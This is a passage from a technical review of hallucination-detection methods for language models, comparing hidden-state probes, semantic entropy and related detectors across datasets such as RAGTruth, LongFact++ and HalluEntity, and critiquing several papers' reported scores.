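CH-Wang and colleagues measured span detection with an F1 score that gives partial credit. Recall is the average share of each annotated span that the probe flagged, and precision is the average share of each flagged span that the annotators had marked. The pooling ensemble scored 0.55 on summaries, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.56 on restaurants, compared with 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56 for the expert. An ensemble of plain linear probes scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the pooling ensemble. Pooling probably adds so little because the model's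 own attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into each hidden state. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test an MLP probe but thought it worth trying because its intermediate units might specialise in different types of hallucination.

Single-layer probes reached 95% of their best score as early as layer 4, and scores then rose slowly and usually peaked between layers 10 and 20. By layer 4 the model has done only a tenth of its processing, so some of the signal may be fairly simple, such as whether a word has any counterpart in the source. Consistent with this explanation, extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, were easier to detect than contradictions at every layer.

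### Training on constructed errors

Labelling a model's own output is slow, and many of the labelled responses contain no error. An alternative is to construct the errors. CH-Wang and colleagues call constructed examples "synthetic" and the model's own output "organic".

Their synthetic summaries came from BUMP, an existing dataset whose creators had edited reference summaries by hand to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, they kept the reference response and changed the source. In one example, the response calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, but the altered source describes him as one of the "least well-known". For the restaurant task, they deleted or replaced randomly chosen attributes in the source. The correct synthetic examples were also reference texts, so Llama wrote none of the synthetic responses.

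They then trained the pooling ensemble on one kind of data and tested it on both.

| Task | Training data | F1 on organic errors | F1 on synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Organic | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Summaries | Synthetic | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | Organic | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Dialogue | Synthetic | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | Organic | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Restaurants | Synthetic | 0.71 | 0.99 |

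A probe trained on synthetic restaurant descriptions scored an F1 of 0.99 on other synthetic descriptions, but only 0.71 on Llama's own, the same as flagging at random. On dialogue, the probe trained on synthetic data scored 0.83, hardly better than flagging every reply. Training on synthetic data clearly beat chance only on summaries, where the average log-probability, which needs no training, did nearly as well. CH-Wang and colleagues correctly describe the probes trained on synthetic data as fairly competitive with the older methods, but on two of the tasks the older methods were also close to random.

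The synthetic training sets for dialogue and restaurants were the same size as the organic ones, so a shortage of synthetic data can't explain the failures on those tasks. The synthetic set for summaries was smaller than the organic one.

Transfer in the other direction worked much better, with probes trained on organic errors scoring 0.90 on synthetic dialogue and 0.94 on synthetic restaurant descriptions. One plausible reason is that the synthetic errors were coarser. The procedure for generating restaurant errors could change all but one of the attributes at once, whereas Llama's own errors could be as slight as turning "low" into "1 out of 5". A probe trained on slight mismatches should also detect gross ones, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

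This result complicates the claim that supplied text and generated text need different detectors. On the dialogue and restaurant data, the same trained probe worked on both kinds of text, provided it had learned from the model's own errors. Transfer from supplied text to generated text worked badly here, and it also failed on TruthfulQA.

Summaries are the exception. The probe trained on organic hallucinations reached an F1 of only 0.17 on the edited summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because BUMP's creators and their own annotators followed different instructions. The choice of threshold may also have lowered the score. Half of the edited summaries contain errors, so flagging a tenth of them at random would also give an F1 of about 0.17. The probe may be unable to distinguish the summaries with errors from the rest, or it may partly distinguish them but flag too few.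 Reporting AUROC as well would have shown which, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Constructed errors also mislead detectors that read only the text. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral-7B model to judge answers against a source. Its F1 was 0.996 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of naturally occurring errors. Part of the gap arises because hallucinations are more common in HaluEval, where flagging every answer would score 0.67, compared with 0.45 and 0.52 on the other two sets. But a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the answers fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.62 and 0.69, so the trained detector had evidently learned to recognise deliberately invented answers. HaluEval's dialogue part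 was one of the three datasets in the mean-shift study, so similar cues may have raised some of the static probes' scores.

### From one task to another

CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one task works on another. They used organic data and gave every probe the same number of training examples, so each probe scores lower on its own task than before.

| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks |
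|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 (dialogue), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 |
| Dialogue | 0.93 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 |
| Restaurants | 0.86 | 0.06 (summaries), 0.71 (dialogue) | 0.71 |

They conclude that the probes generalise poorly. This is right for dialogue and restaurants, where the raw scores make the probes look better than they are. The 0.84 on dialogue is only slightly above the 0.82 for flagging every reply, and the 0.71 on restaurants is the random score. The 0.06 is what a probe would get if it flagged hardly any descriptions.

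The results on summaries don't fit that conclusion. Random flags score 0.43 on summaries, a probe trained on dialogue scored 0.67, and a probe trained on summaries scored only 0.70. The dialogue probe did learn something that helps on summaries, but it may have been little more than the model's confidence, since the average log-probability alone reached 0.64.

The paper does not settle why the probes failed. Each probe may have learned accidental features of its own task, in which case training on many tasks might bring out a common signal, or there may be no common signal to find. In the later experiment, probes trained on six question-answering tasks at once still did much worse on a seventh, which gives some support to the second explanation.

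### RAGTruth and its shortcut

Since 2024 much of the work on grounding errors has used a larger dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's request. The dataset's 2,965 prompts are of three types: everyday questions with three retrieved passages, requests to describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, and requests to summarize a news article.

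Two annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. In one answer about preparing for an ultrasound, the model wrote that the best pictures come "between 20 and 32 weeks" of pregnancy, but the source gives 24 to 30 weeks. Niu and colleagues also count a detail as a hallucination if it is probably true but missing from the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They give many of these cases an extra label so that others can treat them differently.

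Hallucinations appeared in 29% of the answers to questions, about 30% of the summaries and 69% of the descriptions from structured data. Because of this difference, the rule that flags every structured-data response could match SAPLMA's published score. ReDeEP, a detector that estimates how much the model relied on the source and how much on its stored knowledge, did only slightly better than the rule. Dubanowska and colleagues also showed that structured-data prompts, which contain JSON data, are easy to identify from the hidden states. A linear probe on the last token of Llama-2-7B's last layer identified them with an AUROC of 1.0.

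Scoring each task separately removes the shortcut, because the rule then makes the same prediction for every response in a task. The table shows AUROC for Llama-2-7B. The SAPLMA results are from Dubanowska and colleagues' own runs.

| Detector | Questions | Structured data | Summaries | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all structured-data responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
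| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Every detector looks better on the pooled data than on any single task. Within tasks, the linear probe did at least as well as the more elaborate methods, but the ranking isn't stable. With Mistral-7B, for example, SAPLMA scored 0.89 on questions and the linear probe scored 0.65. The test set has only 150 prompts for each task, so differences of 0.05 could easily be chance. Dubanowska and colleagues find that no method is consistently best, which is a safer conclusion than favoring linear probes. The problem with pooling lies in how others used the dataset, since Niu and colleagues had reported their own detection results separately for each task.

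### Outside the training data

Probes transferred poorly from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Dubanowska and colleagues also tested transfer in the reverse direction and between RAGTruth's own tasks, and they describe all the results as close to random. For Llama-2-7B, linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. However, at the layer used for this test, the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they had trained on, so they had little performance to lose.

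The published AUROCs for the linear probes also seem to have been computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of from the probes' scores. They almost always equal the average of the recall on hallucinated and on correct responses, which is what that calculation gives. A probe that ranks responses well but flags nearly all of them, because its threshold does not suit the new data, would then get about 0.5. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the threshold, which could be corrected with a few labelled examples from the new task. A poor threshold can't explain SAPLMA's near-chance result on SQuAD. SAPLMA flagged every answer there, but its AUROC seems to come from the actual scores.

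Newer results also suggest that transfer between datasets is weak and uneven, but not always absent. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes trained only on RAGTruth, using the hidden states of a model that reads the text but does not write it. They scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The highest scores come from the kind of invented answer that is easiest to catch. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for a detector trained on PsiloQA, another dataset with token labels, and tested on RAGTruth. The reverse gives 0.63.

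A usable signal also remains when the data covers only one type of task. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) used only RAGTruth's question-answering data and adapted SAPLMA to score single tokens. The adapted detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, again with a separate model reading the answers. But the data pooled answers from all six RAGTruth models, which hallucinate at very different rates. By Niu and colleagues' counts, GPT-4 hallucinated in 5% of its answers to these questions and Llama-2-7B in 52%. A detector could therefore raise its score by recognising which model wrote an answer, much as the earlier ones could by recognising JSON. It could also use a token's position, since hallucinations in these answers cluster towards the end. Scoring each model's answers separately, and comparing the detector with a rule that uses only position, would show how much of the 0.88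 depends on these cues.

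## Scoring a whole answer or claim from one sample

A detector for factual errors has no source text to compare an answer with, so many methods ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how consistent its answers are. Papers on probes often treat one such score, semantic entropy, as the main baseline, and researchers have tried to match its performance with a probe that uses only one answer, or only the question.

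### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues set out the method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, so that "1932" and "It opened in 1932" fall into the same group. In the simplest version, with pₖ for the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

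H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a bridge opened. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1923. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

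Semantic entropy with ten samples takes about ten times as much compute per question, and it is awkward for long answers. Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing, so they have to be compared claim by claim. Semantic entropy was much worse than the probes of Obeso and colleagues at detecting invented names and dates in long answers, scoring 0.71 against 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, according to the abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

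Semantic entropy measures whether sampled answers agree in meaning. If a bridge opened in 1932 and the model answers 1934 all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the wrong date is not flagged.

### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single run. For each training question, they sampled several answers, computed the entropy and labeled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state of one token, either the last token of the prompt or a token at the end of the answer. Only the training data require multiple samples, so the finished detector takes almost no computation to run.

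These probes need no reference answers, since their labels come from disagreement among the model's answers. Kossen and colleagues also reported that these probes carried over to new datasets better than probes trained directly on correctness. This is plausible because the standard for correctness depends on each dataset's questions and marking rules, while uncertainty may look similar across datasets.

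But the probe is trained to predict a measure that doesn't detect consistent errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times out of ten, the training data labels that question "low". For a probe trained on correctness, the same example would be labelled as an error. That probe could learn to flag such cases if their hidden states differ from those of confident, correct answers.

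### Claims in a long answer

Each claim in a long answer needs its own score. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to do this and tested them on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, while using up to 100 times less computation.

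A saving of that size is believable, because a linear probe needs no extra answers or comparisons. A method that draws 20 extra answers of 500 tokens each has to generate 10,000 tokens, and if the original answer contains 20 claims, checking each claim against each extra answer takes 400 comparisons. The probes also worked on text from other models, using hidden states from smaller open models.

In claim-level detection, it can be unclear where each claim ends, a problem that single-token labels avoid. For example, "Born in Lyon in 1902, she studied chemistry" contains three claims that share a subject. Researchers can trace each claim back to the words it came from, or rewrite it as a separate sentence and run that through the model.

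Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe to detect hallucinated claims in long answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions from LongFact, a set of prompts in 38 subject areas that call for long factual answers. The same model split its answers into claims, wrote search queries for each claim and judged whether the Google results supported it. The researchers then put each claim into a new prompt asking whether it was true, and trained an MLP on the model's hidden states for that prompt. The claims therefore come from the model's own answers, but the hidden states don't come from when it wrote them.

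Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that internal states alone can't reliably separate true claims from hallucinated ones. By "internal states" they mean the probabilities and entropies of the output tokens, so their result doesn't rule out probes. On 223 factual and 223 hallucinated claims, they tried averaging these values over all tokens, over the least certain tokens, and over the tokens in names and other entities. None of these averages did reliably better than guessing. Qin and colleagues blame uncertainty about wording, which matters more in a full sentence than in an answer of a few tokens.

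Hidden states did contain information about whether a claim was hallucinated. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on factual claims and its accuracy on hallucinated claims. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Method | LongFact | Biographies | Trained on LongFact, tested on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model "True or False?" | 69.9% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
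| SelfCheckGPT, 20 extra answers | 69.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| MLP probe | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |

SelfCheckGPT counts how many of the extra answers support a claim. The MLP probe beat it on both datasets without any extra answers, though the probe had the advantage of training labels from web search. Fine-tuning did slightly better than the probe. It trains small added matrices so that the model answers "True" or "False" more accurately. Training the model to also explain its verdicts and answer questions about the claims gave the best result, 79.6% on LongFact.

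In the last column, where the test moved from LongFact to biographies, the probe scored below the simple question, which requires no training. Even on LongFact, the model reached 74.9%, about the same as the probe, when it reasoned before answering "True" or "False", although the reasoning takes many more tokens. Qin and colleagues did not test a linear probe, so their results don't show whether the MLP's extra layers helped.

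Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many flagged claims are false alarms when errors are rare. In the pilot, 223 of the 2,617 claims (8.5%) were hallucinated. If the probe classifies 74.4% of each group correctly, only about 21% of the claims it flags in ordinary text will be hallucinated. Answer length seems to matter less. The fine-tuned detector scored 74.4% on claims from answers under 500 tokens and 75.1% on claims from answers over 1,000 tokens.

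### Where to read a short answer

When an answer contains only one fact, the detector can read a single hidden state, but it still has to select which token to read it from. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) compared several positions and found that probes worked best on the tokens of the exact answer, such as "1932" in "The bridge opened in 1932, after six years of work". By the end of that sentence, the model is processing how long the work took.

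Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, point out that the exact answer is hard to locate in practice. Using the reference answer to find it defeats the purpose, because a detector with the reference answer could just compare the two. Using another language model to find it takes extra computation.

They propose to read the last token of the first sentence instead. After answering the question, a model often keeps writing, repeats itself, changes the subject or contradicts itself, all of which affects the hidden state at the end of the answer. In their experiments on question answering and summarisation, cutting the answer after its first sentence improved every detection method tested, including those that use no probe. The rule suits answers that begin with the fact in question, but in a long answer it leaves everything after the first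 sentence unchecked.

The layer matters as well, and the best one varies between models and datasets. Training a probe at every layer and comparing the results is slow, so Wang, Cao and colleagues looked for a property of the hidden states that would identify a good layer without labels. They settled on intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. It can be estimated from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each hidden state and its two nearest neighbours. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, then

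P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

In one dimension, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Intrinsic dimension usually peaks once in the middle layers and again near the output. Wang, Cao and colleagues choose the first peak that isn't just part of a rise to a higher one. They suggest that this peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects the choice of words. That is still a hypothesis, but the rule picked layers close to the best ones for their MLP probes.

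### Before the first word

A probe can also read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This would let a system send a risky question to a stronger model or a search engine without waiting for a bad answer.

In the bridge example, the model gives the right year in seven of its ten answers. All ten start from the same prompt and therefore from the same hidden state, so such a probe has to give them the same score. It can estimate the chance of an error on this question, but it can't distinguish the seven right answers from the three wrong ones. For the same reason, it can't identify which detail of a long biography is invented.

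*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads the last prompt token at every layer. It trains separate linear probes on each layer's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step, and keeps the best head in each layer. The final score is the unweighted average of the selected probes' outputs before the sigmoid.

Three of the four benchmarks supply the statements in the prompt, so "before generation" means little there. AUROC on these ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The fourth, TruthfulQA, tested six models' own answers, which GPT-5.4 graded, and AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.81.

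Lee and colleagues found that a static direction failed on generated TruthfulQA answers, but they did not train a probe on such answers. Guo and colleagues fill this gap with linear probes, which scored 0.75 with Qwen2.5-7B before the model had written any of its answer. So there is a usable linear signal for these questions, at least about which ones the model will get wrong.

Guo and colleagues also asked whether some layers deserve more weight than others. Let d be the vector of average differences between false and true examples, with one entry per layer, and let Σ be the covariance of the layer scores. The best weights are Σ⁻¹d, the formula behind linear discriminant analysis. The gain over equal weights, as a ratio R of signal to noise, satisfies

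R² = χ² + (1 − t)²/(1 − θ)

Here χ measures how well the differences between layers separate true from false, θ measures how closely those differences follow the average over all layers, and t measures how much the two overlap. If the differences between layers separate true from false only as much as the average would predict, then χ² = t = θ. The right-hand side becomes θ + (1 − θ) = 1, and reweighting gains nothing.

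The measured ratios were close to this case, between 1.02 and 1.12. The fitted weights changed AUROC by at most 0.0072 in either direction and did worse than equal weights when training data were scarce. But averaging over all layers beat the best single layer in all 18 comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.052. All these comparisons used supplied statements, so they are weak evidence about free text.

Guo and colleagues' baseline scores for the probe of Han and colleagues look unreliable. Their reimplementation, tested on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, scored 0.98 with Mistral-Small-24B but only 0.54 with Llama-3.1-8B, where another linear probe reached 0.97. A gap that large on such easy statements suggests a problem with the reimplementation, so these scores shouldn't count against the original method.

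*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) changes what the model computes before the probe reads it. The method inserts a few vectors into the input, usually at the beginning, as if they were extra words. It trains these vectors together with a linear probe, keeping the language model fixed, so that the model processes the text in a way that makes errors easier to detect. With M vectors of d numbers each, there are M·d + d + 1 numbers to train, or about 24,600 for five vectors of 4,096 numbers.

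They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. When applied after the answer, PEP raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.76 to 0.87 for the 32-billion-parameter one. In eight of nine cases, PEP applied before the answer still beat an ordinary linear probe applied after it.

That last comparison probably makes PEP look better than it is. Mrykhin and Malykh chose the best layer for the ordinary probe but kept its penalty on large weights fixed, and Lee and colleagues had found that the penalty makes a noticeable difference. PEP also takes more compute than an ordinary probe, because its vectors at the start of the input change every later hidden state, so the system has to process the prompt a second time. Training took about 85 minutes of GPU time for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, and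 about 27 hours for the largest model on the mathematics questions.

PEP uses a linear final classifier and improved on an ordinary linear probe by changing the hidden states. A linear probe that does poorly on generated text may therefore need better hidden states rather than a nonlinear classifier.

PEP still transferred poorly to datasets it was not trained on. Using Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. It scored 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on the medical questions and 0.52 on mathematics, compared with 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57 for the ordinary linear probe.

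### DRIFT

Lee and colleagues mention one detector, DRIFT, as an apparent counterexample to their finding that probe directions change with the dataset. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (*DRIFT*, 2026) built it to run while the model starts its answer. They suspected that the middle layers encode uncertainty that the last layers discard because predicting the next word doesn't require it.

The detector takes the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one middle layer. A second version also takes those of the answer's tokens. Bhatnagar and colleagues tried an MLP on a single vector, obtained by averaging the hidden states, taking the maximum in each dimension, or keeping only the last token's hidden state. They also tried a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens with learned weights. These detectors have 3 million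 to 37 million parameters, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Each language model answered every question once, and GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. The detector learned to predict these labels by minimising cross-entropy. Three of the four datasets, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, contain short factual questions. The fourth, MMLU-Pro, contains multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

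| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HaloScope, question only | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope, answer | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DRIFT, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Across three models and four datasets, DRIFT had the highest score in 10 of 12 cases. Its full version scored 3 to 7 points higher than the best alternative in each column of the results table. Bhatnagar and colleagues report gains of up to 13 points, based on a comparison of the two question-only detectors on NQ-Open.

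The baselines also used less information than DRIFT. GPT-4o graded more than 31,000 of Qwen's TriviaQA answers for DRIFT, while HaloScope learns from a model's answers without correctness labels and semantic entropy needs no labels at all. The comparison omits a linear probe trained on the same labels as DRIFT, which would have been a fairer baseline. The results also probably contain a copying error, because HaloScope's answer scores on NQ-Open and MMLU-Pro are identical to two decimal places for Qwen and Gemma.

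Giving the detector the answer as well as the question helped in all 12 cases. On MMLU-Pro, where answers contain several steps of reasoning, Bhatnagar and colleagues also ran the detector on partial answers. AUROC rose steadily as the detector received more of the answer, by 4.9 points between the first 5% and the whole text. The gap between the question-only and full versions was about the same, so most of the signal was there at the start and the answer added the rest gradually.

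To test transfer, Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed the layer at 19 of Qwen's 28, trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Most scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 for the question-only version and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. These scores are far better than PEP's on unseen datasets, and the team concludes that a single detector could serve many kinds of question.

The choice of datasets explains at least part of the difference. Three of DRIFT's four datasets contain short factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues had found that linear probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, point in similar directions. PEP had to transfer between trivia, mathematics and medicine. The question-only version may also be detecting obscure subjects, which a model is likely to get wrong in any set of quiz questions.

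DRIFT doesn't show whether generated text needs a nonlinear detector either. Its transformer beat the best MLP by only 0.8 points on TriviaQA, and without a linear probe for comparison, we can't tell how much either gained from being nonlinear. Many of the answers in TriviaQA and NQ-Open are also a single token, so these results don't come from long free-form answers.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also report that Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 85.7% to 91.6% if it declines to answer the 20% of questions that DRIFT rates as riskiest. But by their own count of the labels, Qwen answered only 56.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Declining 20% of them could then raise accuracy to at most 71%, even with a perfect detector. The figures for declining questions are best ignored until somebody explains the discrepancy.

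### Confident errors

Bhatnagar and colleagues write that DRIFT detects uncertainty but not errors the model learned from false training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) show that accurate training data can cause a similar problem. If most people in the data with surnames ending in "-kov" were born in Russia, a model may confidently give a Russian birthplace for an unfamiliar person with such a surname.

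To control the strength of the association, they invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on texts describing half of the people and kept the other half for testing. At ρ = 0, some of the detection methods worked well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, the AUROC of perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention-based score and a linear probe all fell sharply. The same happened when they continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented people.

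Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ increased. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

A simplified mathematical model shows why confidence fails. Let the answer y be either +1 or −1, and suppose that in one region of the data the shortcut is right 99% of the time. The average answer there is

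0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

Any model that generalises well will give outputs close to 0.98 in this region, even for examples it has never seen. The 1% of cases that break the pattern get the same output, so no confidence threshold can separate them from the rest. In another region, where the answer is a coin toss, the average is 0, so outputs for unseen examples stay near 0 and a threshold can flag them. Wang, Dong and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similar training examples, and extend it to very wide neural networks. The proof covers only the model's output, so a hidden state could still contain some other sign of whether the model has seen the person before.

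Such errors may be rare, as in the example's first region, where the model is right 99 times out of 100. A stronger association makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but it also makes the guess more likely to be right, as long as new cases follow the same pattern. The danger is greatest when they don't, for example when people ask mostly about the exceptions.

To test real models, Wang, Dong and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured each association's strength by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear together in Wikipedia. If 30 articles mention both and 100 mention at least one of them, the score is 0.3. As this score rose, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models rated their answers as more certain and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts. Semantic entropy would therefore fall, whether the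 answer was right or wrong.

The two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, also allowed tests of detectors that need access to the model. All of these detectors, including linear probes, did worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the fifth with the strongest association. GPT-5's hidden states were not accessible, so the finding about probes doesn't cover GPT-5.

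The Wikipedia score is a rough substitute for ρ. Two names may appear together because the association is true, and well-known subjects differ from obscure ones in many other ways. The pattern on SimpleQA is therefore consistent with false associations as the cause, but it is weaker evidence than the results on invented people. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested only linear probes. An MLP probe trained on many confident errors and equally confident correct answers would show whether the two can be told apart from the hidden states at all.

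## Flagging invented names, dates and citations as they appear

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them, before the claim is complete. Unlike static probes, these were trained on long answers written by language models, with a separate label for each detail.

### Entities instead of claims

FActScore, a fact-checking pipeline, splits "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" into two claims, "He was born on March 9, 1941" and "He was born in Ramos Mejia". If the second claim is false, that verdict applies to "He was born" as well as the town, so it doesn't identify the words that a token-level probe should flag.

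*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the labels on claims were transferred back to the original text. The researchers started with 157 ChatGPT biographies whose claims were already labelled. GPT-4o divided each biography into short units and labelled them by comparing them with the claims, and the researchers checked and corrected its output. In one example, a date is labelled correct and "Ramos Mejia" is labelled hallucinated. The dataset, HalluEntity, contains 18,785 units, 15% of them hallucinated. The researchers call every unit an entity, including phrases such as "strategic thinking".

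They then tested whether token probabilities alone could find the hallucinated units. With Llama 3 8B, negative log-probability and entropy each had an AUROC of only 0.57. The best AUROC, 0.78, came from Focus, a method that considers only keywords, adjusts for rare words and carries forward uncertainty from earlier tokens. At the threshold with the highest F1, Focus caught 66% of the hallucinated units, but only 38% of its flags were right. Part of its advantage comes from skipping words like "is" and "to", which are rarely wrong. It also flagged many correct names, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale".

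The probabilities came from 17 models that didn't write the biographies, so these results don't show how well ChatGPT's own uncertainty would have worked. But the task is also hard for newer systems. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 on HalluEntity for GPT-5.2, prompted without examples, and 0.80 for its own pipeline with GPT-OSS-120B.

Yeh and colleagues recommended adding probes that use the model's internal states, and Obeso and colleagues did this with a narrower definition of an entity. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries in the text and a detector can judge them as soon as they appear. They also argue that a wrong claim typically contains an invented or misused entity, so a detector that checks entities should miss few wrong claims.

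### LongFact++ and its labels

The probes needed training text with many checkable details, some of them wrong. LongFact has 2,280 prompts, but Obeso and colleagues found that the answers to them were often vague, so they created about ten times as many new prompts and called the set LongFact++. A language model proposed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and wrote 20 questions on each. Another 500 prompts are for biographies, about 1,000 are for text with references, and 500 are for the background of landmark American court cases. Less famous cases led models to refuse, which left little text for training the probes. Each prompt ends with a standard request for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible.

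LongFact++ contains only prompts, and each model under study writes its own answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two main models, each wrote 8,000 long answers for training. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote 2,000. The probes for the two main models were trained on all of these long answers, plus 3,000 short answers to TriviaQA questions.

Claude 4 Sonnet then labelled the long answers using web search. It was instructed to extract the shortest span containing each entity, look it up, and mark it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. An entity had to be both real and correct in context, so a real judge's name would still be wrong in a case that the judge never heard. The median span was five tokens long. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long training answers.

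Entities are labeled as hallucinated when there is insufficient information to verify them. This rule is sensible for a cautious reader, but it groups obscure true details with invented ones. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to flag whatever is hard to find on the web.

The labelling model sometimes hallucinated too. In one example, it flagged a sentence about an investment in Facebook that wasn't in the answer. Obeso and colleagues removed such labels by discarding every span that did not match the original text.

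They also audited the remaining labels. A person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with the labels for 84% of them. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

The second audit tested the labelling pipeline on known errors. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversation and then inserted 904 subtle errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, into 100 samples. The pipeline found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted.

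The labelling model missed 175 errors, all in text it had not extracted. Whenever one of its spans overlapped an inserted error, it gave the right label. In training, a missed error is treated as part of the ordinary text around the entities, which has a tenth of their weight, so the probe gets only a small penalty for flagging it. The test scores only extracted entities, so the reported recall leaves out missed errors and may overstate the share of all errors that a probe would catch.

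### A loss for a whole span

A label covers an entire span, although often only one token is wrong. Suppose the model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2003, and the whole phrase has the label "hallucinated". For simplicity, treat the phrase as three tokens, to which the probe gives scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. These are good scores, because the year is the only mistake. But the token-wise cross-entropy, which compares every token with the label, is

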